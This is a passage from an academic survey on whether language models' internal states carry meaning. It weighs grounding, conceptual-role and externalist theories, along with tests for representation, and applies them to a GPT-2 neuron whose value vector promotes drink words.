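where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. One pair in M might consist of "Open the window!" and a speaker's wish that a listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Listeners rely on the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and on what they know about the situation, such as which window is stuck. Intents are about things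 outside language, although these can include bank accounts and imaginary worlds.

The argument from this definition is that a body of text, however large, contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so it supplies only one half of each pair.

Their thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It later cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages.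 A may accept this, but according to Bender and Koller that is because A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They expect the octopus to fail here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

In the story, Bender and Koller predict that a learner with access only to form will sooner or later give useless answers. This prediction has held up poorly. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, language models often give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Many current models have also been trained on more than form, for example on images, and Bender and Koller said that their argument does not cover such systems. But they also claim that the octopus's "coconut" would lack meaning even if every reply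 were perfect, because nothing connects the word to coconuts, and no answer could refute this claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière isolate it in their own version of the story, in which the islanders may never notice the switch.

Bender and Koller give two shorter examples. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model has English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photos, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need, and say that this is their point. They also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers pick up words better when an adult names what they are already looking at.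 This is evidence about how people learn languages, but a different kind of learner might learn them another way.

The argument builds on the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad posed in 1990 about AI programs that applied rules to symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only more Chinese words in each definition. They could memorise the whole book and still not know that one entry means "tea". Harnad asked how a symbol could have a meaning of its own and not just the one that a human reader gives it. His solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, for example of an object's shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one kind of internal representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory representation comes to be about the object.

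In Bender and Koller's view, nothing found inside GPT-2 could show that the drinks vector has meaning, because the model was trained only on text. They would allow that a model trained on recordings of people ordering, pouring and drinking coffee might have learned some meaning, even if one of its vectors produced exactly the same word list.

### What a learner can get from assertions

One reply to the Java example is that real code includes tests. A programmer might write "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3", which shows what the first line does. Bender and Koller answered that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests would already have more than form. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether assertions would be enough to learn meaning if a learner could request any of them.

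In their set-up, each expression e has a value in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. They write this value as ⟦e | κ⟧. In a language of sums, the value of "2+6" is 8. The learner never sees any values. It can only ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

A system can learn from the oracle that "2+2" equals "4", but not what either expression refers to. Merrill and colleagues deliberately made the oracle a much more reliable source of this kind of information than ordinary text, to find an upper limit on what text could teach.

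Merrill and colleagues call the learner's task emulation. The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of queries to the oracle. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. It must be right in every context where both expressions are valid. The language isn't specified in advance, so one procedure has to work for a whole class of languages.

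Emulation is possible for strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one equals the expression. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. The learner then represents the expression by the position of the first match. For example, "2+2" and "1+3" both match "4" first, so they get the same number. Because values never depend on context, the second program can tell whether two expressions are equal in any context by comparing their numbers.

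The proof of failure uses short Python programs. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n, stated in the program, is less than M, and then prints either leq() or True. M has a fixed value in each language, either a whole number or infinity, but the learner doesn't know it. To emulate the language, the learner must be able to tell for every n whether leq() has the same value as True.

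Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time the oracle confirms that leq() equals True. M could be infinite, in which case the two expressions are always equal. But M could also be 1,001, and then they differ for every n from 1,001 upwards. The oracle's answers are the same in both cases, so the learner ends up with the same representations, which must give a wrong result for one of the two languages at n = 5,000. Asking more questions doesn't help, because any finite list of questions has a largest n, and M could be just above it. So no procedure can emulate every language in this class.

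This result is weaker evidence in the debate than the title suggests. A person who could run the programs but not look up M would learn only what the oracle reveals, and could never rule out a very high limit. The difficulty is having finite evidence for a claim about all numbers, and it would also affect a learner with eyes and hands. Emulation also allows no mistakes, though Merrill and colleagues suggest relaxing that standard in future work. They note that if n has an upper bound, the learner can find M, as far as it matters, by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

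Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas "the dog" in English can refer to different animals depending on where the speaker is. They expect this dependence on the speaker's situation to make learning harder, and think a similar impossibility result probably holds for natural languages. They also point out that if meaning consists in identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense. Their theorems address whether a system can learn from text which expressions are equivalent. A system can represent "2+2" and "1+3" by the same number even if that number carries no information about what four is.

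The theorems don't show whether the drinks vector encodes meaning, because they concern representations of whole expressions. A comparable test for GPT-2 would be whether its internal states represent "her drink" and "her coffee" as equivalent in stories where both phrases refer to the same thing, and as different in other stories. A value vector could help produce such states, but its word list would not show whether it did.

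### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" without an object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" although none exist. San Francisco has no king, but people can reason that one would live in the Presidio. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought of them as different things.

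Reference also doesn't seem to determine the meaning of some concrete words. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or pheromones that intelligent ants use as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so a list of referents cannot determine the concept. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on others, such as payment, so when credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

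On this theory, the meaning of a word lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the equation f = ma. Most people cannot say what force or mass is, but they understand much about both from how they relate to each other and to acceleration. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can convey such relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a single quantity measured over time. These comparisons make it plausible that text contains enough information, but they don't show that a particular model has extracted it. Piantadosi and Hill treat that as an empirical question and consider the evidence promising.

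They don't claim that language models have the same concepts as people. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role and accept that the octopus lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like. The octopus would still have part of the concept of a coconut, just as people had a concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, raises an objection. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from the word "water", for example that water will quench their thirst. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so inferences alone do not determine what a word refers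 to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they don't equate a word's role with its reference. But their theory then leaves open how a model's "water" comes to be about water, and this question matters more for a word like "water" than for one like "justice".

Roitblat raises a different objection to equating meaning with the statistics of text. If a word's meaning were just the contexts in which it appears, any output that fitted those statistics would be correct by definition. But people notice when a model makes things up, so they must know something about meaning that is not in the word distributions. Conceptual-role theory has more room for mistakes, because inferences can be judged by how competent speakers use a word. By that standard, someone who infers that tea is a solid is wrong. If the standard is instead the model's own use of the word, its inferences are again correct by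 definition, because whatever it infers becomes part of its concept.

Roitblat also disagrees with Piantadosi and Hill about what counts as evidence. Roitblat argues that language models represent only statistics because of how people designed and trained them. Piantadosi and Hill hold that one can tell which meanings a model has only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design or training data. The modular addition network supports Piantadosi and Hill on this point, since researchers discovered its sines and cosines by looking inside it, not from its training task.

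If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the drinks vector could contribute to a meaning, but only together with the rest of GPT-2. Copying the vector's 768 numbers into an untrained network would not transfer any concept, because nothing there would activate or use them in the right way. To tell whether the vector does contribute, one would have to check whether its connections to other states match the inferences people make about drinks, such as that someone who has finished her coffee has an empty cup.

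### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that meaning requires reference, but deny that speakers need any contact with what they refer to. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano comes from one mistaken sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The proof was actually Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same words, the pattern would not refer to anyone.

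Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back, through many people, to Peano. This idea comes from externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language associated with Putnam and Saul Kripke. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts to identify what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it, so if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false.

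The octopus cannot recognise a coconut either, but by the same reasoning its word "coconut" may still refer. The words in the messages it intercepts also have a history of use that leads back to actual coconuts, so the messages are more than bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that such histories can fix what a language model's words refer to even if the model has no access to them. They don't claim to have shown that the words do refer, because that depends on whether the model is part of the speech community. They regard its ability to talk with people in ordinary ways as some evidence that it is.

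This argument relies heavily on membership, and it isn't clear what membership requires. Luke took "Peano" to be the name of whoever other people call Peano, and people who can't recognise beeches leave it to experts to say which trees they are. A language model may do nothing like this. Its fluency doesn't show that it does, since the octopus was fluent too. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that speakers intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would fail it. A weaker requirement, that speakers intend to use a word as others do, is harder to dismiss. Even externalists disagree about which systems can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that Butlin (2021) thinks externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such, which would exclude GPT-2.

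Their argument is about the words a model produces, and a value vector is not a word that anyone uses. On their account, whether "coffee" in GPT-2's output refers to coffee depends on whether GPT-2 belongs to the community, not on whether its value vectors are readable or promote a coherent list of drinks. Probes and edits can't settle this, because the relevant facts are about people and history. The theory could be extended so that a vector inherits the reference of the words it promotes, but it is not obvious what the drinks vector would inherit, since it promotes "sushi" and "bar" as well as "coffee".

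### Causal links and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a model's internal states instead of the words it produces. They distinguish five senses of "grounding". Four are links from a representation to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, or to a stored body of knowledge. The fifth is making sure that both speakers in a conversation understand each other. They argue that only the link to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem.

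To be grounded in this sense, a state must carry information about something in the world and have the function of doing so. This account of function comes from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals still have hearts. Likewise, a state inside a brain or a model has the function of carrying information if evolution, learning or training preserved it because it does so. A state with such a function can be wrong. For example, a brain cell whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there.

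GPT-2 has never had direct contact with a drink, but its training text was written by people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that human knowledge is often just as indirect. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and know about it only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as a further link in the chain that passes on such knowledge. Word statistics carry information about the world, as the circle of months illustrates, and that is enough to meet the first condition.

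The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to concern only language. Their main argument is therefore about the additional training that chatbots receive. Developers adjust a model to produce answers that people prefer, and factual accuracy is usually one of the criteria. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so this training favours internal states that track the world. The model doesn't always have to be right, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

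They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough to supply meaning in some domains. Because each situation can be described in many ways, a model can save capacity by representing the situation instead of memorising sentences. Their example is the transformer trained on Othello moves, which tracked the state of the board because legal moves depend on it. They acknowledge that ordinary text is much messier than a game with fixed rules, and expect models to form such representations only in limited domains.

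The theory implies that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into simple steps for the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the body adds nothing to what the language model's states refer to. In an early version of their paper, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict these recordings would have rich sensory data, but like GPT-2, it would learn only from people's contact with the world.

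One difficulty with the argument from chatbot training is that people reward answers they believe, which are not always true. Where a false belief is widespread, training favours states that track the belief. The function of those states may then be to represent what people will accept rather than how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people mostly approve of accurate answers because they know the facts, so the facts still help explain why training preserved those states. But what the states represent would remain uncertain wherever truth and popular opinion differ. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant notion, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

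Two readers raised more basic doubts in comments on a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*. One objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This does not count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that some internal states have content and say explicitly that this does not require understanding. The other reader asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. If the controller's states also have content under the theory, then having content is much less significant than the debate about language models suggests.

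The drinks vector is the same for every text, so only its neuron's activation can carry information about a particular text. If anything is about drinks, it is the neuron as a whole. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, whether it is about drinks depends on why training shaped it as it did. Training may have kept the neuron because its activation tracked whether someone in the text was having a drink, which would help prediction across many wordings, or because "coffee" often follows "a cup of". Either history could produce the same word list. To tell them apart, researchers could train a similar model, save copies along the way, and test which texts each copy predicts worse without the neuron.

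GPT-2 had no training for factual accuracy, so only the more tentative argument applies to it. If the neuron does have content, that content may not match any human concept. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide up the world in "alien" ways that suit prediction. A category that includes coffee, burgers, sushi and bars could be a mild example of this.

### The same measurements, different conclusions

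Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the octopus could give useful advice, but much of it remains even when both sides agree on the facts. For example, Bender and Koller cite research from 2013 on the geometry of word vectors, as do Piantadosi and Hill. Bender and Koller take it to show that networks capture similarity of meaning, which they consider far from meaning itself. Piantadosi and Hill think meaning consists largely of relations of this kind.

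Both papers also discuss machine translation without parallel texts, in which a system learns from separate bodies of text in two languages, without any paired translations. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have matched word vectors across languages in this way, and count it as evidence that text-based models learn the right relations between words. Bender and Koller concluded that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, it would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Better results would therefore strengthen Piantadosi and Hill's case without persuading Bender and Koller.

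According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Since people differ on which senses are trivial, two respondents could have given opposite answers while expecting the same behaviour from the model.

The same work describes a proposal by Pavlick (2023) to settle the question by studying whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This approach suits the conceptual-role theory well, because that theory is about how internal states relate to one another, but it cannot settle the question for theories that make meaning depend on a model's history. If a faulty computer filled a file with random numbers that happened to match GPT-2's weights exactly, every word list, probe and intervention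 would give the same result as before. Piantadosi and Hill would have to credit the accidental model with the same conceptual roles as the original. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, its drinks neuron would have no content when the file appeared, because no training had selected it for anything.

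## Applying tests for representation and understanding

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. In that sense, the drinks vector is a representation by definition, whatever it means. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what the system does. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) illustrates this with BERT. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT stands for parts of speech and has the wrong value for this word.

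Philosophers have proposed conditions for testing such explanations. Harding intends these conditions to fit both theories that base meaning on a state's history and theories that base it on conceptual role, so people who disagree about where meaning comes from could still accept a test's result.

### Conditions for representing something

According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. These criteria are building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. They fit the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, in which representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that interact to serve some function. On this theory, whether a representation is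 correct helps explain why a system succeeds or fails.

Yetman has four conditions, which together are enough for a state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which means behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not upset.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

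A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find their way, but not when they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer used, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller's actions have nothing to do with ink.

Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation condition and denies that correct representation always explains success. Someone who always holds the compass the wrong way round will get lost even with a perfect map. A map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map helps people get from any point in the city to any other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* likewise treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant, but only for beliefs, which it separately requires to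 be accurate.

These examples show that an error need not lead to failure. But they also assume that a map can be wrong about a street even if no one drives down it. If no activation of the drinks neuron could count as a mistake, it would be hard to say what the neuron stood for.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories and argue that language models satisfy all of them. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect the system's behaviour, take part in reasoning that makes sense by everyday standards, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. The list has no separate condition for error because they are already looking for states with truth conditions, meaning states that are true or false depending on how the world is.

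### The neuron behind the drinks vector

Goldstein and Levinstein look for such states in a model's activations, not its weights. Harding's account of information gives a reason for this, because something that never changes cannot reduce uncertainty about anything.

Suppose that half of all passages involve someone having a drink, and that the drinks neuron is active in 80% of those passages and 20% of the others. Learning whether the neuron is active reduces our uncertainty about whether a passage involves a drink from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the activation carries 0.28 bits of information. The value vector carries none, because it is the same in every passage. If we compared many models trained on different texts, their vectors would carry information about those texts, but GPT-2 has only one such vector. The vector by itself therefore fails the information condition, which leaves the neuron's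 activation as the candidate for representing drinks.

The activation probably meets the condition. A neuron that promoted "coffee" in random places would make predictions worse, and training would tend to correct it. Geva and colleagues reported which words the vector promotes, but they did not test whether the neuron's activation predicts that a text involves a drink. Even a positive result would be weak evidence, because some of the 36,864 neurons will correlate with almost any property by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof that the number of such chance correlations grows with model size.

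It is harder to show that the model uses the information. Harding's test begins with probes that predict the property and could plausibly read the state as later layers do. Researchers then change the state so that all of these probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information.

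The drinks neuron almost certainly meets Goldstein and Levinstein's weaker condition of having an effect, because its activation changes the score of "coffee" unless later layers cancel the change. Harding's condition remains untested. Switching the neuron off would not be enough to test it, because other neurons may carry the same information, and this neuron's activation may also carry information about something else, such as restaurants. Harding accepts that two properties can be so closely correlated that there is no fact about which one a state represents. That could be true of "someone in this text is having a drink" and "a word for a drink is likely to come next".

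To explain robust behaviour, the drinks neuron would have to help GPT-2 when the text says "mug" or "flask" or describes coffee without naming it, but it has not been tested on such text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a test of this kind, since it responded to descriptions in several languages. Niu and colleagues' "toothache" edit failed a similar test because it did not carry over to "tooth pain".

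Even if a test gave a clear result, the robustness of the behaviour would be a matter of degree. Yetman concludes that no universal threshold separates robust behaviour from a rule of thumb that happens to work. Yetman discusses a finding that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule worked on common test sets but failed on one designed to expose it. Similarly, a neuron that promoted words for drinks after "a cup of" would do well in most stories but badly in recipes that call for a cup of flour.

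Goldstein and Levinstein's other conditions do little to show that the neuron represents drinks. A single activation is one number, so it cannot mirror the many ways in which drinks resemble and differ from one another. It is also untested whether the neuron takes part in sensible reasoning about drinks. The selection condition is easier to meet, since training adjusted the neuron to reduce prediction errors. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to natural selection, even though training changes weights in a chosen direction and mutations are random. But meeting this condition shows only that the neuron has some function, which may not be to track drinks.

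### Being wrong about coffee

If GPT-2 writes "coffee" where hardly anyone would, it has made a poor prediction, but not necessarily a mistake about coffee. An unlikely sentence such as "He stirred gravy into his tea" could be true, and people often repeat the false claim that coffee stunts your growth. The neuron can be wrong only if its activation stands for something that could be true or false.

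The two most obvious candidates are that someone in the text is having a drink and that a word for a drink is likely to come next. They usually go together, but not always:

| Text so far | Is anyone having a drink? | Is a drink word likely next? |
|---|---|---|
| "She raised the mug and sipped her" | Yes | Yes |
| "They painted the walls the colour of milky" | No | Yes |
| "Still sipping her tea, Maria opened the" | Yes | No |
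| "The lorry brought a load of" | No | No |

Suppose the neuron is active on the sentence about paint. This activation is wrong if the neuron stands for someone having a drink, but right if it stands for the coming word. It is also right if the neuron stands for "a drink or a drink-coloured wall". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse can also cause in poor light. We want to say that the horse causes a mistake, but the correlations fit equally well with a state that stands for "dog, or horse in poor light" and is never mistaken.

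Many philosophers hold that a state's function determines what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe cells in toads that fire at small, dark, moving objects. The cells evolved because such objects were often flies, but on one prominent theory they represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. On that theory, a toad that snaps at a dark pellet has not misperceived anything.

GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token, and the neuron improves that prediction by being active on the sentence about paint. This favours the view that the neuron represents the next word. The neuron could still be wrong, for example by promoting drinks after "a cup of" in a recipe where the next word is "flour", but that would be an error about the text, not about coffee. The other view remains possible if training kept the neuron because it tracked who was drinking.

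Harding proposes testing for misrepresentation by changing a state so that the probes give the true label, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output improves. If it does, the state was misrepresenting the property. Researchers should not copy the state from a text that has the right label, because doing so assumes the model represented that text correctly.

For the sentence about paint, the true label is that nobody is having a drink. Correcting the neuron would lower the score of "coffee" and make the prediction worse, so by Harding's test the neuron was not misrepresenting anything for next-word prediction. The result could differ for another task. If the text continued with the question "Is anyone drinking something?", GPT-2 wrongly favoured "yes", and correcting the neuron made it favour "no", then the neuron would have misrepresented whether anyone was having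 a drink, unless the correction merely made "yes" less likely in general. The third sentence allows the reverse test, in which raising the neuron's activation should help the model recognise that Maria is drinking.

Success in these tests would show that the neuron can misrepresent what a text describes. In a novel, it would correctly represent a character's coffee even though that coffee doesn't exist. To misrepresent actual coffee, it would need a link to the world, and whether a model trained only on text has one is still in dispute. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and that they do not directly represent the world. By that standard, "Coffee stunts your growth" might not be an error in a conversation where people would expect it.

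### Three kinds of understanding

A model could have representations without understanding anything, and Yetman takes no position on whether the two go together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), addresses understanding directly. It treats understanding as grasping connections, and distinguishes three kinds by what they connect.

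*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The evidence comes from features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to one subject in many forms. One such feature responds to mentions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes in faces made of punctuation, and to code that draws eyes. A feature must also be specific, so that one for the Golden Gate Bridge activates most strongly only for that bridge and not for any famous landmark, and it must affect what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz add that a concept can be applied wrongly, and that training can provide the standard for judging this by giving a state a function.

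No one has run these tests on the drinks neuron, and its word list includes burgers and sushi, which is a reason to doubt that it is specific to drinks. Beckmann and Queloz note that features rarely line up with single neurons. GPT-2 could have a concept of a drink that is spread over many neurons, with this one as a small and imprecise part.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things by facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Beckmann and Queloz give feed-forward layers the main role here. In their simplified example, the first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to activate a neuron for the bridge. The neuron then adds something like

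0.9·(San Francisco) + 1.0·(completed in 1937) + 0.8·(designed by Joseph Strauss)

where each bracket is a direction in the residual stream. This sum is the neuron's value vector, and its top tokens would probably include "San Francisco" and "Strauss". One could read the drinks vector in a similar way. Perhaps its neuron responds to cafés and the vector adds what people consume there, which would explain why coffee, burgers and sushi are on the same list. But these words also occur together in text, so the list alone does not show whether the layer is supplying a fact about cafés or a habit of writing about them.

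The model trained on Othello moves provides evidence that a network can also keep track of changing facts. Linear probes could not reliably identify the contents of the squares in the first experiments, but they succeeded almost perfectly once researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that a well-informed classifier could also find a jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation. The simulation has no variable for a jet stream, and nobody would say that it understands jet streams. They answer that the Othello model stores the board in a simple linear form, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, and that editing the stored board changes the predicted moves. They concede that the finding about neighbouring squares is preliminary,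 because random data can produce a weaker version of the same layout and they did not test whether the model uses it.

The third point addresses the worry that the board exists only in the probe. It is less useful for distinguishing the Othello model from the climate simulation, since altering a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather consistently. A better distinction may be that training shaped the Othello model's stored board because the board helped predict moves.

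*Principled understanding* connects many facts by a rule. The main example is the modular addition network, which went from memorising sums to calculating them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that its method meets the conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. A single true principle covers all the sums, replaces a long list of separate answers and gives correct results for new cases. They rank this as the highest kind of understanding, above understanding concepts and facts about the world. But the network has learned only how to combine 113 tokens, which suggests that a system can have the highest kind while lacking most of what the lower kinds involve.

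### Rules and shortcuts side by side

Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised passages and shallow rules of thumb to general methods, and they do not claim that models usually work in the ways described above. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to words like "plays" and "sport" by promoting sports in general, and another responds to the name by promoting basketball.

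A model can also rely on shortcuts even when it has learned a rule or representation that applies. Some models contain components that correctly handle the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. These associations between words interfere with the learned rule, so the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is that all vegetations are institutions. The Othello model seems to rely less on its stored board in the last moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb are enough by then.

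People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that explains more. They conclude that a correct answer from a model deserves less trust than the same answer from a person who understands the subject, because we cannot tell which mechanism produced the model's answer. This also makes it risky to generalise from one neuron to another. Neither the circles in a network that does addition nor a neuron that only completes "in large part" is evidence of whether the drinks neuron follows a rule or merely completes phrases.

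### The objection from presupposition

A more basic objection is that theories of representation assume what they are supposed to explain. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have states that are about something, and distinguishes three levels. Smoke carries *natural information* about fire because the two occur together. A *statistical encoding* compresses the regularities in a body of data, as the weights and activations of language models do. A *content-manipulable representation* is about something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards, not only by an observer's.

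Wu argues that the main theories cannot explain how a system gets from the second level to the third. The philosopher Fred Dretske, for example, tried to build representation out of natural information. He proposed that a state that correlates with something acquires the function of indicating it during a learning period. Wu objects that the system can acquire that function only if it is already organised to use its states in the right way, and that organisation is what the theory needed to explain. Wu proposes no replacement and does not claim that the theories are wrong about systems that already have representations. Wu thinks language models make the gap important because they perform well without clearly having made the transition.

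The objection does not rule out tests, since people could tell living things from stones long before anyone could explain how life began. Harding's test of use also avoids the circularity, because it requires only that the output get worse when researchers remove some information. But this makes the test easy to pass, even for a simple industrial controller. One could also require that later layers treat the neuron's activation as being about drinks, but that requires knowing what such treatment consists of, and Wu finds the theories unhelpful on this question.

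Wu also denies that complexity determines whether a state is a representation. A simple state can be one if the system is sensitive to what the state is about. If the system's operations instead follow the state's position among the regularities of the data, the state is only a statistical encoding, however sophisticated. This distinction is close to the question of whether the drinks vector encodes meaning or word statistics. The evidence on that question is so often ambiguous because meaning and word statistics go together in ordinary text, and only unusual cases like the painted walls can separate them.

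Wu's requirement that errors be errors by the system's own standards is stricter than Harding's. If a later layer reduced the drinks neuron's effect when the context showed that nobody was drinking, that might count as a correction. However, training would produce the same adjustment if "coffee" had merely become an unlikely next word.

### Neuron, layer and model

Researchers can describe a mechanism at several levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this with biology, where one scientist treats the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event and another explains it by channels opening in the cell's membrane. Neither description is the only true one, and their usefulness depends on what one wants to explain. Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, from its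 content. Geva and colleagues identified a possible vehicle. Williams and colleagues list as open the question about content, which is whether models represent facts about real things or only the distribution of words.

Landau and Keren hold that content depends on the parts of a system that use a state as well as on what causes it. If so, nobody can determine what the drinks neuron stands for by examining only the neuron and its word list. Understanding depends even more on the whole system. A person can understand a recipe although no single nerve cell does. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that GPT-2 understands nothing because none of its feed-forward layers understands anything, or that a layer has understanding because the model containing it gives intelligent answers.

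One experiment illustrates the second mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects. In one story, Jane makes a bundle of thick cloth on a stick to wipe up water, and John later uses it on a spill. In other versions, the object had the wrong shape, purpose or use. Each change made GPT-4 less likely to call it a mop. Shape and use mattered more than intended purpose, as they do for people. This suggests that "mop" has a fairly rich conceptual role in GPT-4, although Musker and Pavlick did not claim that the model reasons about causes. The study doesn't show which layers were responsible.

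Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system with beliefs and desires must have stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and they found the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

None of these tests concerns consciousness. Yetman's typical examples of representations are unconscious, such as the structure a listener's brain assigns to a sentence. A neuron could pass every test for representing drinks without the model having conscious experience, and failing the tests would not show that the model lacked it.

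### What the proofs of 2026 add

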